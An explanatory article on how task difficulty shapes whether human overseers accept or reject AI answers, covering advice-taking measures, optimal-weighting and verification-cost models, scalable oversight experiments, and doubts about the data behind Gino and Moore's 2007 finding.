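# How task difficulty changes whether human overseers defer to AI judgments or dismiss them

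## What it means to defer to an AI or dismiss it, and how both are measured

Human oversight of AI means having a person judge an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. That person can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Psychologists have studied the same choice with human advisers for decades, and a well-known claim from that research is that people dismiss advice on easy tasks and rely on it too much on hard ones. If people treat AI the same way, their oversight is weakest on hard tasks, where they need it most.

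A history teacher, for example, might be asked to accept or reject an AI's answers. The first question is how much a 15 percent tip on a 60-dollar bill would be, and the AI answers 9 dollars. She does the sum in her head and compares. If she makes a mistake and gets 8, she may well reject a right answer. The next question is whether a patient with failing kidneys can safely take a certain drug at a certain dose. The AI answers yes and adds a paragraph of reasons. She has no answer of her own to compare with this one. She can go by how sensible the reasons sound or by the AI's record, but she can't learn much about this patient from either.

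The teacher is the overseer here. A weaker AI model can do the same job, and the same measures apply to it.

### The advice experiment

Much of the evidence on advice comes from one simple procedure. A participant makes a first estimate, sees some advice, and then gives a final estimate. Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025), in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, ran it with photographs. Participants typed a guess at the age of a face, read a line that repeated their guess and gave the advice (the average guess of an earlier group), and then entered a revised age with the photograph still on the screen. The standard measure is how far the person moved, as a share of how far they could have moved:

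$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, reads advice of 140, and settles on 112. They moved 12 of the 40 sweets toward the advice, so the weight is 12/40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person kept their original guess, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice exactly.

When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula's denominator is zero and researchers have to drop the trial. The weight is negative when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it; Phillips and colleagues discarded weights beyond 1.3 in either direction. These problems complicate comparisons between easy and hard tasks. On an easy task the first guess is usually close to good advice, so more trials drop out, and in those that remain a tiny shift can look like a large concession.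 Someone who starts at 100, reads 102 and ends at 101 has a weight of 0.5. Averages can also obscure individual differences, since a mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving part of the way toward the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it outright while the rest ignore it.

The weight also does not show whether moving was wise. If the jar holds 150 sweets, the person should have moved further than 112, and if it holds 100, they should not have moved at all. The best possible weight depends on how accurate the person and the adviser each are. Researchers call it egocentric discounting when people give their own estimate more weight than its accuracy warrants.

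### Counting switches

On a yes-or-no question, an overseer can't move partway towards the AI's answer, so researchers instead count how often she switches to it. They count switches to right advice separately from switches to wrong advice. Suppose an overseer answers 100 such questions, sees the AI's answer to each, and can then change her own. She gets 60 right alone, and the AI gets 80 right. She keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

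| Her first answer | The AI's answer | Questions | She switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 50 | none |
| wrong | right | 30 | 18 |
| right | wrong | 10 | 6 |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | none |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output when one would have done better without it. She does this 6 times. Under-reliance means rejecting correct AI output, which she does 12 times, when she keeps a wrong first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes all four outcomes. The other two are a justified switch and a justified refusal to switch.

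*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two ratios that can be calculated from these counts. Relative AI reliance is how often she corrects a wrong first answer when the AI is right, here 18 of 30 times, or 0.6. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps a right first answer when the AI is wrong, here 4 of 10 times, or 0.4. The switch fraction, a cruder measure, is how often she switches to the AI's answer across all disagreements, here 24 of 40 times.

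Published figures for over-reliance need some care because their denominators vary. Her 6 errors are 60 percent of the cases in which she could have made that error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the field's measures, lists a definition that divides by all 40 disagreements, which makes the same 6 errors 15 percent. The review also describes an older measure that counts every final agreement with a wrong AI answer as over-reliance. That adds the 10 questions on which her first answer matched the AI's wrong answer, though the AI did not change her mind on any of them. Researchers cannot tell these two kinds of error apart if an experiment shows the AI's answer straight away, without recording a first answer.

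These measures record what people do, which can differ from how much they trust the AI. People may trust an AI and ignore it, or distrust it and follow it anyway because they are short of time. The measures also assume one right answer and one moment of decision, which a conversation with a chatbot often lacks. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a user may adopt part of a reply and reject the rest, and that the AI's influence can build up over many turns. Experiments have mostly kept to questions with known answers.

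### Why heavy deference can be sensible

The overseer in the table ends with 72 right answers: the 50 on which both she and the AI were right, 18 good switches, and 4 good refusals. That is more than the 60 she would have scored alone, but less than the deference baseline of 80, the score she would have got by always accepting the AI's answer. The competence gap is the difference between the AI's 80 and her unaided 60.

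Suppose a more trusting overseer with the same first answers switches on 27 of the 30 questions where the AI is right and 9 of the 10 where it is wrong. She commits 9 over-reliance errors instead of 6, and she scores 78. Judged by over-reliance alone, the first overseer would look better, even though she scores lower. An overseer's score equals the deference baseline, plus the wrong AI answers she replaces with right ones, minus the right AI answers she rejects. In this example, right AI answers outnumber wrong ones three to one among the disagreements, so an overseer loses points if she is sceptical in general rather than on the items where the AI is wrong.

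*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which a person is right 60 percent of the time on a task and an AI is right 99.999 percent of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. Grading by outcome counts this as over-reliance, while grading by strategy counts it as exactly what the person should have done. The paper also describes two loan applications with identical details, on which the AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so outcome grading counts following the AI as right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld conclude that it is better to grade strategy. That seems right for judging the person, but outcomes are still useful to count, since a wrong dose harms the patient however reasonable it was to accept it.

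Two overseers can also fall short for different reasons, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate them. The paper defines reliance as the probability of following the AI when person and AI disagree, which for the first overseer is 24 in 40. It then compares the person with an ideal judge who has the same information. If we assume, generously, that the questions contain enough clues to spot every AI error, the ideal judge follows the AI on only the 30 disagreements where it is right, and scores 90. If that judge had to follow the AI only 24 times, as the first overseer did, the score would drop to 84. Of the 18 points between her 72 and the ideal 90, she therefore loses 6 by following the AI too seldom and 12 by following it on the wrong questions. Telling her to trust the AI more could recover the 6, but recovering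 the 12 would take something that helps her tell good answers from bad ones.

### Hard to answer, hard to check, hard for the AI

Whether she can tell them apart depends on the task, and here the word "difficulty" causes trouble, because it covers three separate things.

Answering difficulty is how hard it is to produce a right answer, and checking difficulty is how hard it is to tell whether a given answer is right. Fok and Weld illustrate the gap between them with a maze. Finding a way through may take a long search, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This only helps confirm that a way through exists, since a bad path does not prove that there isn't a good one. A small change to the question can also remove the advantage. If the overseer needs to know which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them leaves most of the work still to do.

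Checking can also be hard even when every step is easy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser who must decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. Comparing two entries takes seconds. But if the schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one, a check chosen at random finds the fault one time in 200, and a hundred independent random checks still miss it about six times in ten. A computer would check all 200 without tiring, but a person has limited attention and, on a long technical proof, may lack the knowledge to check even one step.

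Difficulty for the AI need not match either of the other kinds. A model trained on the relevant textbooks can easily answer a question that most people can't, and a model can also fail at something its overseer finds obvious.

A formula from Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, keeps the three apart. When a worker hands a task to an AI, checks the result, and redoes it on finding an error, the chance of ending with a right answer is

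$$p_a + (1 - p_a)\,\phi\,p_w$$

where $p_a$ is the chance that the AI is right, $\phi$ the chance that the worker notices an error, and $p_w$ the chance that the worker then gets it right. With an AI at 0.8 and both of the worker's chances at 0.5, the result is 0.85. Make the task harder to answer, so that $p_w$ falls to 0.1, and the result is 0.81. Make it harder to check instead, with $\phi$ at 0.1, and the result is again 0.81. In both cases the human adds almost nothing, for different reasons: one worker finds errors and cannot fix them, and the other could fix them and does not see them. Make the task harder for the AI alone, with $p_a$ at 0.4, and the result drops to 0.55. The formula does leave out half of the present subject, because in it a right AI answer always gets through. A worker who rejects good output has no place in it.

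Studies often fail to separate these kinds of difficulty. A researcher who swaps easy questions for hard ones may change all three at once. If participants then follow the AI more often, they may be deferring sensibly to an adviser that is still good at the task, or relying on one that now does as badly as they do. The weight of advice is the same in both cases. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, note that researchers usually measure difficulty for people and for AI separately and in different ways, such as by a group's average accuracy for people and the spread of the model's output probabilities for AI. They also distinguish how hard a task is from how hard it feels. The teacher who got the tip question wrong, for example, found it easy. Phillips and colleagues measured actual difficulty as the distance between first estimate and advice, which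 is also the denominator of the weight of advice, so the two measures are related by construction. Raees and Papangelis observe that much of the work on reliance leaves out task difficulty altogether.

### Why AI training depends on these judgments

An overseer's verdicts may also affect how a model is trained. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce more of what they rated highly. If the raters accept persuasive wrong answers, training rewards the model for producing them. Developers can have another AI do the rating, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes such machine labels as sometimes brittle or exploitable, so someone still has to evaluate the AI rater. Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that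 anyone who hopes to align AI with people's wishes has to run experiments on how people reason and where their biases lie. After training, the outcome still depends on human judgment each time a user decides whether to act on an answer.

People most want AI's help where their own judgment is poor, which is also where their ratings are least useful. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably judge the work of a more capable AI. The term's meaning has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition, about making good use of limited human oversight, and a 2022 one, about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. It also reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

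To test a method of this kind, researchers need to know when the overseer is wrong, which is difficult if the AI knows more than they do. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using a task on which the model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts must get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end. In Cotra's illustration, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has learned from a lot of research and a lot of nonsense. They may not consult a clinician or open a medical book. If a test set has known answers, researchers can mark the results against those instead of using experts.

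A good score in such an experiment still has to be compared with something. An overseer's own unaided score is easy to beat, because blindly accepting a better-informed model's answers also beats it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore ask whether an oversight method beats the deference baseline, which is the score from simply deferring to the model. That baseline depends partly on the experiment's design. In some experiments, the experimenters instruct the AI to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so always accepting its answer yields 50 percent, and an overseer who scores 70 percent has improved on that. If the AI picks its own answers and is right 80 percent of the time, an overseer who scores 70 percent would have done better to accept every answer.

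## What a rational overseer would do as tasks get harder

How far an overseer should defer to an AI as tasks get harder depends on how much harder they get for each of them. A teacher who knows less about drug doses than about restaurant tips has more to gain from an AI's help with the doses, but the AI may also make more mistakes on them.

### Estimating a number

Suppose she and the AI each estimate how many sweets a jar holds. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, so the direction of her miss gives no clue to the direction of the AI's. Her standard error, $\sigma_h$, is the typical size of her misses, and $\sigma_a$ is the AI's. Squaring each gives an error variance. If she gives the advice a weight of $w$, her final estimate has an error variance of

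$$(1-w)^2\sigma_h^2 + w^2\sigma_a^2$$

This is smallest where its slope with respect to $w$ is zero, which happens when $w\sigma_a^2 = (1-w)\sigma_h^2$. Solving for $w$ gives the best weight on the advice, her error variance divided by the sum of the two:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

| Task | Her standard error | The AI's standard error | Best weight on the advice | Standard error of the final estimate |
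|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy for both | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| hard for both | 40 | 40 | 0.5 | 28.3 |
| hard for her only | 40 | 10 | 0.94 | 9.7 |

If a harder task makes both her errors and the AI's four times as large, her final estimate also gets four times worse, but the best weight on the AI's estimate stays at 0.5 because the two are still equally accurate. If only her errors grow fourfold, the best weight rises to 0.94. If only the AI's errors grow, to 40 against her 10, it drops to 0.06. So an overseer should defer more on harder tasks only when the difficulty hurts her accuracy more than the AI's.

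To use the formula, she needs to know the ratio of the two errors, and misjudging it makes her final estimate less accurate. If she weights the two estimates equally on the task that is hard only for her, her final error is 20.6 instead of 9.7. If she gives a weight of 0.94 to an AI that is no better than she is on the easy task, her error is 9.4 instead of 7.1, and she loses most of the benefit of a second opinion. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, an online text on forecasting, derives the same rule for any number of independent estimates and calls it "a bit too aggressive" in practice. Her errors and the AI's may also not be independent. If the same bad photograph misleads both of them, her estimate adds less. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, the best weight for the AI in the table's bottom row rises from 0.94 to 1.

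The weight people give an AI's advice seems to depend on how large they believe its errors and their own to be. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants saw photographs of people, along with an AI's recommendation, and judged how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants who were ten points more confident in their own judgment, on a 100-point scale, gave the AI about 0.03 less weight. Those who believed the AI to be ten points more accurate gave it about 0.03 more. Both differences are small but in the direction the formula predicts. They are correlations between people, not effects of something the experimenters changed.

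### Accepting or replacing an answer

For right-or-wrong questions, the formula from Huang and colleagues needs extending to allow for an overseer who rejects right answers. Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy, $k$ the share of its right answers that she keeps, and $c$ the share of its wrong answers that she corrects. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = pk + (1-p)c$$

The AI alone scores $p$, so she improves on it only if

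$$(1-p)c > p(1-k)$$

The left side is the wrong answers she corrects, and the right side is the correct answers she replaces with wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these same two effects for methods that overrule a majority vote, and notes that some overrides have neither effect because they replace one wrong answer with another.

Suppose the overseer keeps 95 percent of the AI's right answers. If the AI gets 60 of 100 questions right, she spoils 3 of those answers, so she must correct more than 3 of the 40 wrong ones to improve on the AI's accuracy. This means $c$, the share of wrong answers she corrects, must exceed 0.075. If the AI gets 90 right, she spoils 4.5 and has only 10 wrong answers to correct, so $c$ must exceed 0.45. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 95.2 percent, she can't improve on it even if she corrects every error.

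An overseer can raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones, even if she is much better at spotting the AI's errors on the easy ones. Suppose she changes 5 percent of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones at both levels of difficulty. If the AI is right on 60 percent of hard questions and she corrects 10 percent of its errors, she scores 61 percent, one point better than the AI. If it is right on 90 percent of easy questions and she corrects 40 percent of its errors, she scores 89.5 percent, half a point worse.

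*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When it disagreed with people, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right, and rejected its answer 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. Putting these averages into the formula above suggests that people kept about 82 percent of the AI's right answers and corrected about 45 percent of its wrong ones. Given how many right answers they overrode, they would have had to correct about 60 percent of the wrong ones to match the AI alone. People beat the AI in some of the datasets, but on average they lost more by dismissing good advice than they gained by catching bad advice.

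Whether people should simply have accepted more of the AI's advice depends on the task. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so accepting more advice would have raised their scores even though they were poor at telling good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis would not call that appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts everything is merely complying. In a dataset on book reviews, people scored 88 percent and the AI 84, and only getting better at spotting the AI's errors would have helped them much. A rational person who is bad at a task should accept more of the same AI's advice than someone who is good at it, but Berger and colleagues found no such systematic difference between weak and strong performers.

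### When one missed error outweighs many good answers

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, even when some do more harm than others. If an AI gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and an overseer keeps 95 percent of the right answers and corrects 30 percent of the wrong ones, she spoils 45 answers and fixes 30, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points. But if the answers are drug doses, needlessly rejecting a safe one may require a phone call to a pharmacist, while accepting a wrong one may kill the patient. The overseer is worth having if a missed error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection.

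The number of cases matters too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants now build their products with AI, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The number of harmful approvals still rises by half. The paper also points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If so, as an AI improves and its errors become rarer, the overseer must catch a larger share of them to be useful but is less likely to catch any given one.

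Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to choosing an AI for people to work with. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers a person who either accepts the AI's answer quickly or spends time solving the problem herself. Extra accuracy on problems she would have solved anyway helps her little. A less accurate AI can be the better choice if it makes fewer errors on the answers she accepts without checking.

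### Misjudging who finds the task hard

If people depart from these formulas, one reason may be that they misjudge how they compare with their adviser. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) argue that this could happen without vanity or false modesty, because people know something about how they did on a task but less about how others did.

Someone about to take a ten-question quiz expects to get 5, and expects the same of everyone else. The quiz is easy and she gets 9. Her four extra points must come partly from the quiz being easier than she expected and partly from her having a good day. If she gives the two equal credit, she will guess that other people got about 7. They also averaged 9, so she believes she is two points ahead when she is level. After a hard quiz on which she and everyone else got 1, the same reasoning leads her to guess 3 for the others, and she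 believes she is two points behind.

Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students, who each took 18 trivia quizzes and could earn money by correctly guessing their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The average score was 8.86 on easy quizzes and 0.71 on hard ones. After allowing for real differences in score, the students placed themselves 0.48 of a question too high relative to the other person on easy quizzes, 0.04 too high on medium ones and 1.36 too low on hard ones. These errors did not fade as they took more quizzes. The students were also too sure of their guesses at every level of difficulty. The ranges they were about 90 percent confident in contained the true score only 73 percent of the time.

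Applied to advice, the account predicts that people will give others' opinions too little weight on easy tasks, where they think they are better than average, and too much on hard tasks, where they think they are worse. Gino and Moore had already tested this prediction with human advisers in 2007.

With an AI adviser, though, the same mistake can have the opposite effect. Suppose the overseer expects both herself and the AI to be off by about 20 on a typical task. On a hard one, she can tell that her own error is nearer 40, and she guesses that the AI's has risen half as much, to 30. By the weight formula, she should then give the advice a weight of 0.64. If the AI's error has also risen to 40, the right weight is 0.5 and she defers too much. If the AI's error is only 10, the right weight is 0.94 and she defers far too little, even though she defers more than she does on a typical task. So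 even if people defer to AI more as tasks get harder, they may not be deferring too much.

There is also some doubt about how well the theory predicts people's comparisons of themselves with others, which matters most here because the weight they give advice depends on that comparison. Grieco and Hogarth tested the theory in four experiments and found that it predicted people's estimates of their own performance well. When people compared themselves with others, however, they showed no overconfidence, and they were extremely underconfident when they had several alternatives to choose from.

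### Deciding that a check isn't worth the effort

People may also accept wrong answers because checking seems like more work than it is worth. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that over-reliance is often a strategic choice, in which a person weighs the drawbacks and benefits of doing the task alone, verifying the AI's answer, or accepting it with no effort. The researchers observe that people rarely send their boss an email program's suggested reply when the message is important.

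Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worth doing. Suppose an AI drafts a report and a mistake in it takes 5 minutes of checking to find on average. Repairing it takes 10 minutes if she finds it, and it costs 600 minutes later if she doesn't. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is higher than

$$\frac{\text{average time to find a mistake}}{\text{cost of missing it} - \text{cost of repairing it}} = \frac{5}{600 - 10} \approx 0.85\%$$

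If 5 percent of drafts contain a mistake, the best plan in Lijo's model is to check each draft for about nine minutes, which leaves mistakes in 0.85 percent of them. If mistakes take ten times as long to find, at 50 minutes each, the threshold rises to 8.5 percent. The 5 percent error rate is now below the threshold, so she stops checking and all the mistakes get through. This is a sensible response to drafts that are harder to check, since the AI is no worse than before and she knows how often it makes mistakes.

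Oversight gets worse when the overseer misjudges how reliable the AI is. Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was told that the drafting AI erred one-tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show mathematically that workers who overrate an AI may cut their effort so much that a more capable AI makes the pair perform worse. If workers underrate the AI, the pair's performance still improves as the AI gets better, but more slowly.

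Missed errors often harm someone other than the overseer too. Huang and colleagues model a worker who does the checking while the employer suffers much of the damage, and find that the worker may delegate too much and check too little even without bias. A small difference in how well someone detects errors can switch their best choice from checking to not checking. Paying people for accuracy becomes less effective as the AI improves. If the AI errs once in a thousand answers, even perfect checking changes only one answer in a thousand. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

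Even someone who bears all the consequences of her decisions can make worse decisions with advice than without it. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) consider a decision maker who gets advice from an AI and can then pay for more information, as a doctor might order tests. If the patient can be in only two possible states, the advice never lowers the expected quality of a fully rational doctor's decision. With three or more states, it can, because the advice may leave her sure enough to skip a test that would have given her useful information. The patient is then no better off, though the doctor may be, because she saves the cost of the test.

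### Where the two explanations disagree

Both explanations allow over-reliance to rise with difficulty, so finding that it does rise would not distinguish them. They make different predictions when only one thing changes at a time:

| What changes | If people misjudge who finds it hard | If people avoid costly checks |
|---|---|---|
| The question is harder to answer, but answers are still easy to check | They defer more | They check, and over-reliance does not rise |
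| Answers are harder to check, but the question feels no harder | Little changes | They accept more wrong answers |
| A right answer earns more money | Little changes | They check more and accept fewer wrong answers |
| The task is easy to do and to check | They dismiss good advice | They check the advice and use it |

On an easy task, where a quick check would show that the AI is right, the effort of checking can't explain why an overseer rejects its answer. It might explain why she never reads the advice, if solving the problem is faster than reading it, but then she should usually get the right answer herself. So if people do reject good advice on easy tasks, something like Moore and Healy's account must be part of the reason. But that account doesn't explain why anyone would accept a wrong answer they could have caught with a little more work.

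Some evidence suggests that the effort of checking discourages people from overriding AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could earn money for accuracy were more likely to override the AI's advice, and their answers improved. But they were still less willing to withhold judgment than people who had no AI, so effort was probably not the only obstacle. Moore and Healy's students misjudged their standing even though they could earn money by guessing it correctly, which fits the idea that better pay doesn't correct honest mistakes.

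Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that an easy-to-follow explanation from the AI would reduce over-reliance more on hard tasks than on easy ones, because it saves more effort when the task is hard. They tested this with mazes, in which they could make the route harder to find without making the explanation harder to check.

### A simulation in which over-reliance rises with difficulty

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who each face 100 tasks. On each task, a user can solve the problem alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. Users tend to pick whichever option looks best given the effort it takes and what they believe about the AI. Those who check the answer learn how good it was, while those who accept it unchecked get a noisier and more favorable impression.

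Over-reliance in the simulation rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest with a poor AI, or 0.16 with a good one. Biswas scores each unchecked acceptance as 1 if the answer was wrong, 0.5 if it was partly right and 0 if it was right. The average is therefore not the share of wrong answers that users accepted, and it rises whenever the AI gets worse, even if users behave exactly as before.

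Over-reliance can also be above zero when nobody has made a poor decision. Biswas gives the example of an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, partly right 10 percent and wrong 10 percent. If accepting its answers unchecked is the best option, a user who always does so still scores 0.15. Biswas therefore prefers to measure regret, or how much worse off users are than if they had chosen the best option. Among four combinations of good or poor AI and easy or hard tasks, regret was highest with a good AI on hard tasks, at 0.44, although over-reliance there was only 0.12. Users deferred so readily that they seldom kept a right answer of their own when the AI was wrong. With a poor AI on hard tasks, over-reliance was 0.28 but regret was only 0.17, because the users would have done badly alone too.

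Peers' behaviour also had a large effect. When users could see their peers accepting answers unchecked, and this made doing so more attractive, they went from checking 29 percent of tasks to almost none, and over-reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. In a similar setting, cutting the cost of checking by three quarters raised the checking rate only from 4 to 12 percent and did not reduce regret.

The model cannot confirm that real people rely on AI too much when tasks are hard, because Biswas built much of that result into it. As difficulty rises, the equations make the AI less accurate, make its errors harder for users to spot, and make checking take more effort. Those are reasonable assumptions about the drug-dose question, but the three kinds of difficulty do not always rise together. With different assumptions, the curve could be flatter or slope the other way. Biswas calls the model a theoretical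 tool and did not fit it to data on real users. The assumptions are enough to produce the pattern, but finding out whether they are true requires observing people.

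## Experiments on advice from other people

Long before psychologists studied advice from AI, they studied how people use each other's advice, and they repeatedly found that people use too little of it. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw each question again, with their own answer and one from another student, and could change their answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

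One question was when the Suez Canal opened. In Yaniv's illustration, a participant answers 1905 and the adviser 1830. The canal opened in 1869, almost exactly midway between the two answers. The advisers were students much like the participants, so the best weight on their advice was about 0.5. Participants gave it an average weight of 0.27, which on the canal question would produce a final answer of 1885, still 16 years too late. Of the 30 participants, 28 gave advice an average weight below 0.5. Taking some advice made their answers more accurate, but not as accurate as they could have been.

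### Why people discount advice

Two earlier papers had found the same egocentric discounting. In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then stopped telling them how accurate they were and offered them advice. People took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves, and took more as the gap in experience grew. Someone who wants to be accurate should do this, but by Yaniv's account they moved only 20 to 30 percent of the way towards the advice. Even experienced people took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer put down to a reluctance to reject help completely. People also took advice to share responsibility for the judgment.

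*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies that measured how much weight people gave advice and a fourth that measured their willingness to pay for it. Participants noticed whether advice was good or poor, but they discounted both. They formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

Researchers disagree about why people discount advice. One proposed cause is anchoring, in which people start from their first estimate and adjust too little. But anchoring alone would not explain the experiments cited in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur* (Wang and Du, 2018), in which people discounted advice they had received before they saw the task and could form a first estimate.

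Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. If so, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, since they can think of more reasons. Yaniv found that they did, but this is weak support, because someone who knows a lot of history ought to give a random student's answer less weight anyway. Wang and Du also point out that people discount advice on unfamiliar questions, where they have hardly any more evidence for their own estimate than for the adviser's.

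In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), Soll and Mannes compared how people combine two estimates from others with how they revise their own estimate after hearing someone else's. Participants got identical feedback on the accuracy of past judgments. They averaged other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when revising their own. People evidently know how to average but are less willing to do it when one of the estimates is theirs. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) likewise found that having already formed an opinion biases how people weight the opinions of others.

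Wang and Du think people discount advice because they are confident in their own judgment and also lack trust in the adviser. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* likewise notes that anchoring and unequal access to reasons can both contribute to discounting. Some of the discounting may not be a mistake. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* concedes that participants in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice. But trusting others too readily can do people serious harm outside the laboratory, so a habit of caution that loses them a few shekels in an experiment may prevent much larger losses in the rest of their lives.

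### How much advice people take on average

Several researchers who later worked with Phillips and colleagues on judging faces pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 39 percent of the way towards the advice. The true figure may be lower, since the pattern of results suggested that studies in which people moved less were missing from the literature.

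How good the adviser seemed had the most influence on how much weight people gave the advice. People moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser seemed poor, 37 percent when the adviser was described in neutral terms, and 48 percent when the adviser seemed good. The first two figures did not differ reliably, so people treated an unknown adviser much like a bad one. The advice's actual accuracy had no clear separate effect, although the researchers could establish it for only 35 percent of the results. Age, gender and culture did not predict how much weight people gave the advice.

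The pooled analysis did not test whether people take more advice on harder tasks. Its closest comparison was between questions with one right answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts, such as restaurant ratings or stock prices. When the adviser's quality was unknown, people moved 35 percent of the way toward the advice on the first kind of question and 55 percent on the second. Being unsure may well make people more open to advice, but this comparison doesn't isolate difficulty, because rating a restaurant is not a harder version of counting coins. Without a right answer, it is also impossible to judge whether 55 percent is too much. Evidence on difficulty itself has to come from individual experiments.

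### The claim that people overweight advice on hard tasks

The claim that people dismiss advice on easy tasks and rely on it too much on hard ones comes largely from *Effects of task difficulty on use of advice* (Gino and Moore, 2007). Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, then saw another participant's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers apparently made the task harder by blurring the photographs, a method that Wang and Du later reused. Participants received advice automatically in one of the two experiments and had to seek it out in the other. LeCompte's summary for investors, *How Investors Do (or Don't) Take Advice*, reports 61 participants, mostly university students.

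According to the abstract of the 2006 working paper, which the blog Resource Connection reprinted that year, participants in both experiments underweighted advice on easy tasks and overweighted it on difficult ones. The advisers faced the same task as the people they advised and were no better informed, so a blurred photograph should have reduced everyone's accuracy about equally. The best weight for advice should therefore have stayed at 0.5, as in the formula for two equally accurate estimates.

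If 0.5 was the best weight, "overweight" has to mean that people gave advice a weight above 0.5 on the hard task. *Seeking advice* cites Gino and Moore in support of Yaniv's explanation, on the grounds that people facing a harder task have fewer reasons for their own estimate. But someone with no reasons for either estimate should weight the two equally, so Yaniv's explanation can account for a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 but not easily for a rise beyond that. Moore and Healy's account, in which people believe they are worse than others at hard tasks, does predict weights above 0.5.

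Gino described the finding in the *Harvard Business Review* in March 2006, before the article came out. Law Department Management Blog's *Advice biases that vary by the problem's difficulty* used it to advise corporate lawyers not to dismiss advice too quickly when they think they know the answer, and to be a bit more sceptical of advice on hard questions. LeCompte suggested that many investors overestimate their advisers because investing is difficult. If people actually give advice too little weight on hard questions too, telling lawyers to be more sceptical on those questions would make their judgments worse.

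### Doubts about the data

There are now good reasons not to rely on this paper. After other researchers alleged that Gino had falsified data in several other papers, which she denies, some of her co-authors set up a website, Many Co-Authors, to report where the data in their joint work came from. Moore wrote there in November 2024 that he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data for the 2007 paper. He says he never had access to the raw data from either experiment and lacks the data needed to reproduce the published results. He also reports that a replication did not confirm them, and that he is "unsure what to think about the truth or replicability of the paper's claims".

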